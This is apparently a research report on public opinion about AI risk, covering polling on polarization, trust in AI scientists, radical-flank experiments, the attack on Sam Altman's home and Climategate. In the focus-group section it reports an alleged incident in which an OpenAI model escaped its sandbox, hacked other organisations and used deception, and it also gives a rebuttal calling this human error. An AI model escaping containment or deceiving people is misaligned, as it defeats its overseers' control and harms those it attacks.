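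In law, a conspiracy is an agreement to do something illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and such an agreement can be public and well meant. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The slowdown suit therefore does not meet the test for a conspiracy theory, because it depends on neither secrecy nor a wish to do harm.

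The lawsuit also has to meet legal standards that conspiracy theories don't. The plaintiffs must identify an agreement, and courts have held since 2007 that similar conduct by competitors is not enough to suggest one. Three executives who endorse a rival's essay on the day it appears may have made a deal with him, or they may just share his opinion. The companies can respond, and a judge can dismiss the case, though a believer in a plot would take the dismissal as proof that the judge was involved.

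### Is belief in general AI a conspiracy theory?

In an October 2025 essay in *MIT Technology Review*, Heaven compares belief in artificial general intelligence, the idea behind much of the alarm, to a conspiracy theory. The belief doesn't allege a plot, as a conspiracy theory must by definition, so the comparison is about how the belief works. Heaven argues that it can survive any disappointment, because nobody agrees on what would count as general intelligence and believers can always move the date. Heaven also argues that it offers salvation, or doom, to people who think they have seen what others miss.

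This was a reasonable criticism of how some people talk about AI, and part of it still holds. A company can announce that it has achieved general intelligence whenever that suits its investors, and a sceptic can always name a task that machines cannot yet do.

A belief that people can sustain only by making excuses should not keep leading to results that outsiders can check. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was such a result, because a computer can verify each step and nobody has to trust Anthropic. Keeley's conspiracy theorists had to explain away more and more evidence over time, whereas people who expected AI to do research-level mathematics have had less to explain.

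One proof, which a mathematician helped to guide, does not show that machines can match people at everything. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because answers are easy to check. But concern about AI catastrophe does not depend on machines matching people at everything, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if it could not do other work, such as running a restaurant.

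### Late disclosure

The first claim was persuasive mostly because of facts that Humans First could have published itself. Its founders' jobs and the center's loan were legal and ordinary, since new campaigns often start with money from older ones. But the group left them off its website, so an opponent could look them up and present them as an exposure. Readers who checked would find that the loan was real, and might then trust the accompanying story about censorship, for which there was no such evidence. Because Kremer refused to state the loan amount, readers could imagine any figure.

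Public First Action is a type of American nonprofit that can campaign without publicly naming most of its donors. Anthropic's $20 million contribution is public, but it is only a quarter of what the group has raised.

Disclosing funding does not stop accusations: the Bitcoin Policy Institute built a story of foreign influence from published grant lists. But disclosure leaves accusers less to reveal. In its article on Humans First, Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. Readers can discount the reporting for that reason, but nobody can claim to have uncovered the connection.

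## Has opposition to AI become polarized?

Americans' opinions of AI companies have become polarized, while their support for regulation and their opposition to local data centres have not. It is less clear whether concern about AI has. Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned in mid-2025, but some polls since then have found Democrats more worried. These attitudes are separate, so someone can fear AI, admire the company that makes their chatbot and still want stricter regulation.

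Polarization means a widening gap between the views of opposing parties' supporters, and a country can be divided without it. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in October 2026, but each party's supporters could be split in the same way. A large gap between the parties isn't polarization either if it stays the same size, so the best evidence comes from questions that pollsters have asked more than once.

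The table compares answers to questions asked more than once, taken from Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last column shows which party's supporters were more likely to hold the opinion, and by how many points.

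| Opinion | Source | Dates | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Anderson and Bishop | 2023 to June 2025 | 46% to 51% | 59% to 50% | Republicans +13 to Democrats +1 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–March to June–July 2026 | 45% to 41% | 38% to 36% | Democrats +7 to +5 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center | 2024 to Feb 2026 | 59% to 65% | 60% to 53% | Republicans +1 to Democrats +12 |
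| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–March to June–July 2026 | 77% to 80% | 53% to 58% | Democrats +24 to +22 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–March to June–July 2026 | 57% to 69% | 39% to 54% | Democrats +18 to +15 |

Each Annenberg survey included only about 500 to 650 supporters of each party, so a two- or three-point change in the gap between the parties could easily be due to chance.

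### Concern about AI

When Pew first asked in 2021 how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The gap then closed as Democrats' concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in June 2025 and Republicans' concern fell by nine points after 2023.

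*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found the same balance in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans placed AI in the top two of five categories of risk to society.

By June 2026, 52% of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same as a year earlier. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports this result by age but not by party. The total could have stayed steady while concern rose in one party and fell in the other, as happened with age groups. Between 2024 and 2026, concern rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Young Americans lean Democratic, so some of the growth in Democrats' concern may come from young people worrying about jobs.

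Other polls from 2026 found party gaps of different sizes. In the Annenberg survey that summer, Democrats were only five points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The different questions may explain much of this discrepancy. Opinion may also have shifted over the summer, and Trump attacked efforts to limit AI in the same month as the YouGov poll.

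There is less evidence on whether fear of catastrophe is polarized. In the April 2025 poll by Eichen and colleagues, Democrats were seven points more likely than Republicans to say that AI will threaten humanity's future. The other YouGov poll on AI ending humanity found a 17-point gap, but between liberals and conservatives, who usually differ more than Democrats and Republicans do. These figures suggest that fear of catastrophe is now more common on the left, but they do not show how fast the gap is growing.

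The gap between the parties also depends on which effect of AI a pollster asks about. In the summer Annenberg survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, a gap of 21 points. The gap was 16 points for jobs but only nine for privacy and for children's safety online. In the spring survey, 57% of each party expected AI to help medical research. The widest of these gaps is on the environment, which the parties already disagreed about before AI became an issue.

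Even on the environment, AI has divided Democrats and Republicans less than older industries have. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, reports a 2025 poll in which Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about the environmental effects of every industry included. The gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

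### Opinion of AI companies

In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in America, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By 2026 the gap was 12 points. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say their opinion of AI had improved over the past year (44% to 35%).

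Pew found a change of the same size when it asked about confidence in AI companies. In 2024 distrust was almost identical in the two parties. By February 2026 it had risen by six points among Democrats and fallen by seven among Republicans. Overall distrust was 59% in both years, so the overall figure alone does not show this change.

The simplest explanation is that the White House changed parties. Trump launched Stargate alongside OpenAI, and people tend to think better of companies that their own party's leader supports. Anthropic's results fit this explanation. Early in 2026 it angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its party gap in the Harris poll was one point, and it ranked 15th overall while OpenAI ranked 68th. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said the AI firms, except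 for Anthropic, have "all shifted to the right".

Two companies are too few to prove that party leaders caused the change. Age may also have contributed, since 42% of the youngest adults in the Harris poll expected AI to harm the job prospects and wages of people like them. And 53% of Republicans still have little or no confidence in the companies, so distrust is not purely a Democratic attitude. A safety group that criticises AI companies can still find a large audience in both parties, though it can no longer assume the two audiences are equally receptive.

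### Support for regulation

Most Democrats and most Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Democrats are much more likely to think so, but the gap did not grow between the two Annenberg surveys of 2026. The share of Republicans who thought regulation was about right fell from 38% to 31%, and the share who wanted more rose from 53% to 58%, a rise small enough to be chance. Whether the government could regulate AI well is a separate question, and Democrats became more doubtful about that after Trump returned to office.

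The change in views of data centres is much clearer. Opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans in about four months. Opposition can therefore grow quickly without becoming more polarized, if both parties' supporters move in the same direction.

The gap is much larger when a question names politicians. In the spring survey, the centre also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap is nearly three times the gap among the same people on whether the government had done too little. Comparing two presidential candidates partly measures party loyalty, so the gap will be large on any subject. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that AI regulation still had the smallest gap of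 the eight issues, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. About 22% of each party's supporters thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump.

Neither party has a settled lead on the issue. Within about three weeks in the autumn of 2026, three polls asked voters or adults which party they preferred on AI:

- A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage, as Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported in mid-September.
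- Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published a week later, gave Democrats a significant advantage and found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation.
- Navigator Research gave Democrats a small advantage in early October, with many people unsure or trusting neither party.

Voters who do not know which party to trust on AI have less reason to adopt a party's position on it. That could change if the parties' leaders take clearly opposite sides.

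### An experiment with political messages

Political messages about AI do not necessarily polarize people. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. At the time, AI and automation barely featured in the main parties' election programmes or their leaders' Facebook posts in any of the three countries.

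The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two and described the future as uncertain. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and chose whether to support one of three matching petitions on Change.org.

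Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Battiston and colleagues describe their findings as similar in all three countries, but the pessimistic statement raised the share by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where the effect was not statistically significant.

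The statements were worse at getting people to act. Among people who saw no statement, 45% were willing to sign a petition. The optimistic statement reduced this by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5, while the pessimistic statement made no significant difference. A warning about lost jobs could therefore persuade people that politicians should do something without making them any more willing to sign. Only about 3% of participants signed on the website, and about half of those chose the balanced petition.

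The messages also tended to bring people's views closer together. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement increased worry about jobs mostly among those who were initially optimistic. Among people willing to sign a petition, those who had read the optimistic or balanced statement were more likely to choose the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that the messages reduced polarization, which they define as the popularity of the optimistic and pessimistic petitions relative to the balanced one. This definition does not directly measure the gap between parties, though they found no significant difference in the effects by political ideology.

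This conclusion also has limits. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles a warning from an AI critic, did not make people more likely to choose the balanced petition. The statements increased polarization among some groups, including people over 65 and people who already disliked technology. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

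The experiment tested messages about jobs and the economy, not about catastrophe or secret plots. The politician was fictional, so participants could not follow a leader they already supported or reject one they disliked. The results suggest that the subject of AI does not divide people by itself, but they do not show what happens when a president and his opponents start arguing about it.

### Left against right, or the public against the powerful

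The main division over AI may not be between the parties. In *American Politics in Two Dimensions* (2021), the political scientist Joseph Uscinski and colleagues used national surveys from 2019 and 2020 to argue that Americans' political opinions vary along two largely independent dimensions, left versus right and anti-establishment orientation. The second combines the feeling that a corrupt elite rules over ordinary people, a tendency to see politics as a struggle between good and evil, and a readiness to believe in conspiracies. People with a strong anti-establishment orientation were more likely to support outsider candidates such as Trump and Bernie Sanders, and to accept conspiracy theories and political violence.

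This account would explain why Steve Bannon and Sanders could share a stage to warn about AI, and why Republicans and Democrats in rural Texas could fight the same data centres. They disagree about taxes and immigration but are all suspicious of very rich companies. If the account is right, people who both worry about AI catastrophe and belong to conspiracy movements should be found in both parties, among those who most distrust the people in power. Polls that sort people only by party would miss this overlap.

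Eom and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They grouped people by how far they accepted science as a source of knowledge and guidance for society, and compared the groups' views of AI:

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | High acceptance of science | Low acceptance of science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is in the top two categories of risk to society | 49% | 47% | 48% | 53% |
| AI is in the top two categories of benefit to society | 27% | 29% | 37% | 18% |
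| Support federal funding for AI research | 54% | 45% | 62% | 32% |

Views on the benefits of AI and on research funding differed far more by acceptance of science than by party. Neither made much difference to views on the risks. People who distrust scientific institutions and people who trust them may therefore be equally worried about AI but disagree about whether scientists should get money to work on it. However, distrust of science is only one part of distrust of the powerful. The measure of acceptance also includes confidence that science and technology benefit society, so some of its connection with views of AI is built into the measure.

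The two-dimensional account is partly circular too, because anti-establishment orientation includes a readiness to believe in conspiracies. It also does not explain why Republicans' distrust of AI companies recently fell while Democrats' rose. Party loyalty evidently affects whom people regard as the establishment, since someone who distrusts the powerful regardless of party should not feel better about OpenAI because a new president likes it.

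### The overlap or the party leaders?

The public alliance between safety groups and populists cannot have closed the gap in concern between the parties, because they were already equally concerned in June 2025, four months before Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the statement on superintelligence. There is also no sign that the alliance put Republicans off regulation. Their support did not fall between the first Annenberg survey, which ended in March 2026, the month Humans First launched, and the second, which began after the group's May letter to Trump. But the dispute over data centres was growing during the same months and could have hidden a small effect in either direction.

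It is also hard to separate the influence of party leaders from that of the overlap, because Trump promotes the AI industry while Bannon, one of his best-known supporters, attacks it. A Republican who distrusts OpenAI might be following Bannon, believe in a plot, or just be upset about a higher electricity bill. Neither the party polls nor the experiment by Battiston and colleagues can distinguish these motives.

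An experiment could separate the effects of trust and party by keeping the policy the same and changing who endorses it. Everyone would read the same proposal to test advanced AI models before release. Some would learn that safety researchers supported it, some that a well-known conspiracy theorist also supported it, and some that the leader of their own party supported or opposed it. If the conspiracy theorist's endorsement attracted distrustful people in both parties and repelled trusting ones, the overlap between AI catastrophe concern and conspiracy movements would be dividing the public by trust in those in power. If only the party leader's position mattered, the overlap would have little to do with polarization.

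## Does association with conspiracy movements reduce trust in AI safety researchers?

Nobody knows yet, because no public survey seems to have measured how much Americans trust AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Surveys have measured opinion of AI scientists in general. Experiments on animal rights and climate campaigns suggest that an extreme group could either improve or damage a moderate one's reputation.

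### Trust in AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared how Americans see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Between 1,500 and 1,750 members of a nationally representative panel answered each survey. They rated the scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 items covering credibility, bias, prudence, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. The table shows some of the results. Higher scores are more favourable, so a low score on unintended consequences means people think the scientists' work causes them.

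| Measure | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all items | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| Variation in ratings explained by ideology | 2% | 17% | 31% |

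AI scientists had the worst overall rating, which Walter and colleagues attribute mainly to unintended consequences, the item on which AI scientists scored lowest. But AI scientists trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52). People seem to think AI scientists are fairly competent but doubt that these scientists can be relied on.

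These doubts depend little on politics. Liberals rated all three groups more favourably than conservatives did, but the gap was smallest for AI scientists and narrowed from 0.48 points in 2024 to 0.28 in 2025. Walter and colleagues also compared how strongly ideology predicted each set of ratings, using Cohen's q, which measures the difference between two correlations. In 2025 the difference was small between AI and science in general (0.29) and moderate between AI and climate science (0.48).

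The last survey took place in February 2025, eight months before Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, so this alliance cannot have caused the low ratings. Ratings of AI scientists did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025. Repeating the survey now could show whether they have changed since.

The study also covers people who follow media where conspiracy theories often circulate. After allowing for ideology and other media habits, people who used more far-right media rated climate scientists lower, but their ratings of AI scientists were not significantly different. Users of alternative-health media rated AI scientists slightly lower in 2024. By 2025 that difference was no longer significant, although they rated scientists in general clearly lower. These audiences therefore do not seem especially negative about AI scientists.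 However, the study did not measure conspiracy beliefs, and it cannot show what other people would think of a scientist who appeared in such media.

It is also unclear how far opinions of AI scientists apply to safety researchers. Someone who hears "AI scientist" probably thinks of a person who builds chatbots, and may blame that person for the consequences that safety researchers warn about. Safety researchers might then seem more trustworthy. But many of them work for AI companies, so people might see them as part of the same group.

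Some of the distrust may come from the word "AI". Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024), in *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, asked 2,780 Americans from an online panel to rate a random selection of scientific occupations. Computer scientists scored 5.05 out of 7 for trust, almost the same as climatologists (5.04) and well above the midpoint. Marine biologists had the highest score (5.54) and political scientists the lowest (3.71). AI safety researchers were not on the list. Computer scientists do not seem to have an unusually bad reputation, although the scores are not directly comparable with those of Walter and colleagues because the sample leaned slightly liberal and the question was different.

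Eom and colleagues found the same worry about unintended consequences in their October 2025 survey. In it, 69.5% of respondents expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% expected valuable ones. Respondents still wanted more of the policy debate about AI to focus on science (57%) than on the public's values (42%), which suggests that people are willing to listen to experts. Eom and colleagues also say that the parties' supporters differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but give no figures for this. They did not ask about safety researchers either.

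### Who gives the warning

People may judge a warning about AI by who gives it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script.

In the first round, in July 2026, the script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of a recent incident. By Engagious's account, an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", a closed testing environment, then hacked other organisations and used deception. The incident is named after one of the hacked organisations,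 Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

Pew had found in February that Republicans distrusted AI companies less than Democrats did, so distrust of these companies does not easily explain why conservatives rejected the first argument. Conservatives in the groups were wary of bureaucracy, so they may have heard the warnings as an argument for more of it. They may also have thought it odd for people to sell a product they considered so dangerous.

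These results are only suggestive. Focus groups are too small and too carefully selected to represent the public, and Engagious does not say how many people took part or who paid for the research. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, and added an argument that AI is dehumanising and an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. The document recommends a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so its purpose was to find messages that work.

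In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, Anirudh Dinesh argues that the Hugging Face incident was a chain of poor human decisions and that no rogue AI escaped. Such an accident could still justify stricter testing, but safety groups that describe the incident as an escape could lose credibility with people who later read Dinesh's account.

The Engagious groups are the closest thing to evidence on unpopular endorsers of AI warnings. They suggest that the wrong endorser can weaken a warning for part of the audience, but none of the three men is a safety researcher, and the script did not mention conspiracy theories. The damage may also be limited, because first-round participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign could therefore fail to convince people about extinction and still keep their support for its policies.

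### Guilt by association

Guilt by association means judging people by who they associate with instead of by what they say or do. Associations can be relevant, since a researcher who depends on a company for money may be less critical of it. But associations cannot show whether a particular safety test was sound.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) uses this kind of argument against METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The article says that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, that METR collaborates with RAND, and that RAND gets more than half its funding from the federal government. It also describes another AI safety researcher as a former fellow of an organisation involved in tracking disinformation. It concludes that AI safety is beginning to resemble the "censorship industry", a partisan class of supposedly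 neutral experts. Even if all these connections are real, they would not show that METR's evaluations contain mistakes.

The article appeared during a wave of similar attacks. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes social media accounts that accused people who warn about AI, including former AI company employees, of running a paid campaign for left-wing or "globalist" causes. Johnston says that industry insiders and political groups have amplified these accusations. He accepts that well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. He does not measure whether the attacks changed anyone's opinion.

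In these attacks, critics object to safety researchers' ties to liberals, wealthy donors and the government, rather than ties to conspiracy theorists. Some of the critics even describe a hidden globalist campaign themselves. An alliance with Bannon might therefore protect researchers from the charge that they belong to a liberal elite, at least among people who like him. Among people who dislike him, it could reduce trust in them, just as the conservative ties of Humans First worried some progressives before its protest in New Jersey.

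### Experiments on radical flanks

Researchers who study protest call the more extreme groups in a movement its radical flank. A radical flank could make the whole movement look unreasonable through guilt by association. It could also make moderate groups look reasonable by contrast.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants in the first read about an invented animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails on streets, and in some cases called for violence against farmers. All participants then read the same description of a second group, which demonstrated peacefully.

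People who read that the first group used extreme tactics supported it less than other participants did (an average of 2.99 versus 3.94) but supported the second group more (5.25 versus 5.01). The first group's aims made no significant difference to support for the second. An experiment on the climate movement found a similar benefit for the moderates, and its participants were also more willing to sign a petition or attend an event for the moderates. The gains in support were small, about one seventh of a standard deviation in each experiment.

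Simpson and colleagues attribute the benefit to contrast. After reading about blood on the streets, people saw a peaceful demonstration as less radical, identified more with the demonstrators and so supported them more. The experiments did not fully establish this sequence. The researchers measured how much people identified with the group but did not manipulate it, and someone might identify with a group because they already support it.

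*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six earlier experiments in which people gave less support to movements that used extreme protest actions, such as blocking highways and damaging property. This was true of causes as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion. People thought the actions immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement and identified with it less. Even natural sympathisers became less supportive, according to *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020), a news article about the research.

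The two sets of results are compatible because Feinberg and colleagues asked about the movement that used extreme tactics, while Simpson and colleagues asked about a separate group that did not. Whether an extremist helps or harms a moderate therefore depends partly on whether people see them as belonging to the same group. Simpson and colleagues think that a moderate group can benefit from publicly distancing itself from a radical one, and that its opponents can cancel this benefit by linking the two. Their experiments may have made the groups easier to tell apart, because participants read about both within minutes. People who learn about the groups weeks apart may be more likely to confuse them.

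Outside the laboratory, disruptive protests have not always damaged their cause. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, commissioned three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each in Britain, before, during and after a series of disruptive climate protests. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports that support for climate policies did not fall. But people can keep supporting a policy while thinking less of its campaigners.

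These experiments tested extreme tactics and aims, not conspiracy theories. An ally who makes baseless claims might do more damage to a researcher than to a protester, because a researcher's influence depends on getting facts right. Gligorić and colleagues found that people's trust in scientists correlated strongly with how moral (0.64) and how competent (0.53) they thought the scientists were. Morality mattered most for scientists who work on contentious subjects, such as the climate. A safety researcher could therefore lose more trust by seeming to exploit a dishonest ally for publicity than by seeming to have chosen a foolish one.

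### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, travelled from Texas to kill Altman. It alleges that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn down the building. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors.

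The document gives an unusually clear account of the alleged motive, discussing AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026). Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty, and details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The stated motive may therefore not be the whole explanation.

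The passages that prosecutors and reporters have described express a fear of extinction and do not mention a secret plot. The attack therefore links violence to AI catastrophe concern itself, and safety groups cannot blame it on conspiracy theorists who joined them later. Other threats have different origins. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who applied to Anthropic under a false name and allegedly threatened employees' children as punishment for a supposed theft.

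Critics quickly linked the suspect to the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said that he had posted 34 messages on the group's public Discord chat server over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He had held no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack and accused a few commentators of using it to discredit peaceful campaigners. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the attack "a despicable and utterly indefensible act". The institute is PauseAI's largest funder, so a critic could use the suspect's messages against both groups.

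Stop AI, a smaller group that protests outside AI companies' offices, was more directly connected to an earlier threat. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that one of Stop AI's cofounders had threatened to murder people there. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported at the time that both groups condemned violence and that the episode raised doubts about building an activist movement around AI safety.

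*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how the groups tried to distance themselves from extremists. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, said she had expelled Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law in their protests. Stop AI said it had removed both founders in 2025. It also said that Moreno-Gama had once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

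In Goldman's interviews, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy technology, and thought that ignoring the groups' concerns could lead to more extreme behaviour. PauseAI similarly argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone. One attack cannot settle this disagreement. The suspect had read messages about extinction, which fits Weiss-Blatt's argument, but he had also found two peaceful groups and allegedly turned to violence anyway, which is some evidence against PauseAI's. Whether warnings of extinction radicalise people has no bearing on whether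 the warnings are true.

Support for regulation did not measurably fall after the attack. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,241 Americans in both February–March and June–July 2026. The share of them who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 percentage points, with a margin of uncertainty from a 0.3-point fall to a 7.1-point rise. A large drop is therefore unlikely, but the survey was not designed to study the attack, and the data centre dispute could again have hidden a small effect. The survey also did not measure opinions of safety groups or researchers, whose reputations could have suffered even as support for regulation held up.

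### From other movements to AI

The flank experiments would be most reassuring for safety researchers who work separately from populist campaigners and can point to clear differences with them. They are much less reassuring for researchers who sign a letter with those campaigners, because a shared letter can make the two groups look like a single movement. A letter that makes only ordinary policy demands may limit the damage, but many people will hear who signed it without reading it.

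An alliance might also affect different people in opposite ways. Bannon's followers could come to trust Geoffrey Hinton more for signing the same statement as Bannon, while people who despise Bannon could come to trust Hinton less. Average trust might then barely change, even if opinion of safety researchers began to divide along political lines, as opinion of climate scientists did. This prediction comes from research on other movements and other scientists. For AI, there is evidence that the public had a poor opinion of AI scientists before the alliance began, and that company heads' warnings failed to persuade some conservatives in focus groups. But nobody has measured how a conspiracy theorist's support affects a safety researcher's reputation.

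## What happened when climate policy met conspiracy theories?

Conspiracy theories have affected climate policy in two ways. After climate scientists' emails were stolen in 2009, people accused the scientists of inventing the danger they warned about. The emails did limited and uneven damage to trust in scientists. More recently, people who think aircraft secretly spray the public with chemicals have campaigned against solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Their campaign helped bring about bans in three American states, though so far there has been almost nothing to enforce the bans against.

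### The stolen emails

In November 2009 somebody broke into a server at the University of East Anglia, in England, and posted online more than a thousand emails and other documents from its Climatic Research Unit. Governments were about to meet in Copenhagen to negotiate a climate treaty. Critics, who called the affair "Climategate", picked out a few messages and accused British and American scientists of exaggerating global warming, suppressing research they disagreed with, and conspiring to delete emails that the public had a right to request.

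In the best-known message, Phil Jones, the unit's director, described a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in some tree-ring records, which scientists use to estimate temperatures from before good measurements existed. In recent decades these records had stopped matching thermometers, which showed warming, and the "trick" was a way of handling the mismatch on a graph. Without this context, the message sounds like a confession.

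The emails were real and some were embarrassing, but the charge of fraud was a separate claim that investigators could check. A review led by Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, found no reason to doubt the honesty of Jones and his colleagues, but criticised them and their university for not being open enough, particularly when outsiders asked for information. Pennsylvania State University cleared Michael Mann, who had corresponded with Jones, of all four charges it considered. By then Jones had temporarily stepped down, both men had received death threats, and a US senator had called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists.

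To measure the effect on the public, *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared a survey of 2,164 Americans in late 2008 with one of 1,001 around New Year 2010.

| Opinion | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is happening | 71% | 57% |
| Human activities mostly cause it | 57% | 47% |
| Somewhat or very worried about it | 63% | 50% |
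| Trust scientists as a source on it | 83% | 74% |

The emails can explain only part of this drop. Other polls had found that belief in global warming was already falling months before the theft, as unemployment rose and news coverage of the climate shrank. Only 29% of Americans had heard of the affair, and about a quarter had followed it at all. Of those who had followed it, 53%, or about 13% of all adults, said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists. Leiserowitz and colleagues also found that 66% of that group agreed that scientists had conspired to suppress research.

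Of the conservatives who followed the story, 80% said they trusted climate scientists less because of it, compared with 9% of the liberals. Political views, values and demographic traits together accounted for 57% of the variation in lost trust. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and someone who had never trusted climate scientists could easily have blamed the emails when a pollster asked.

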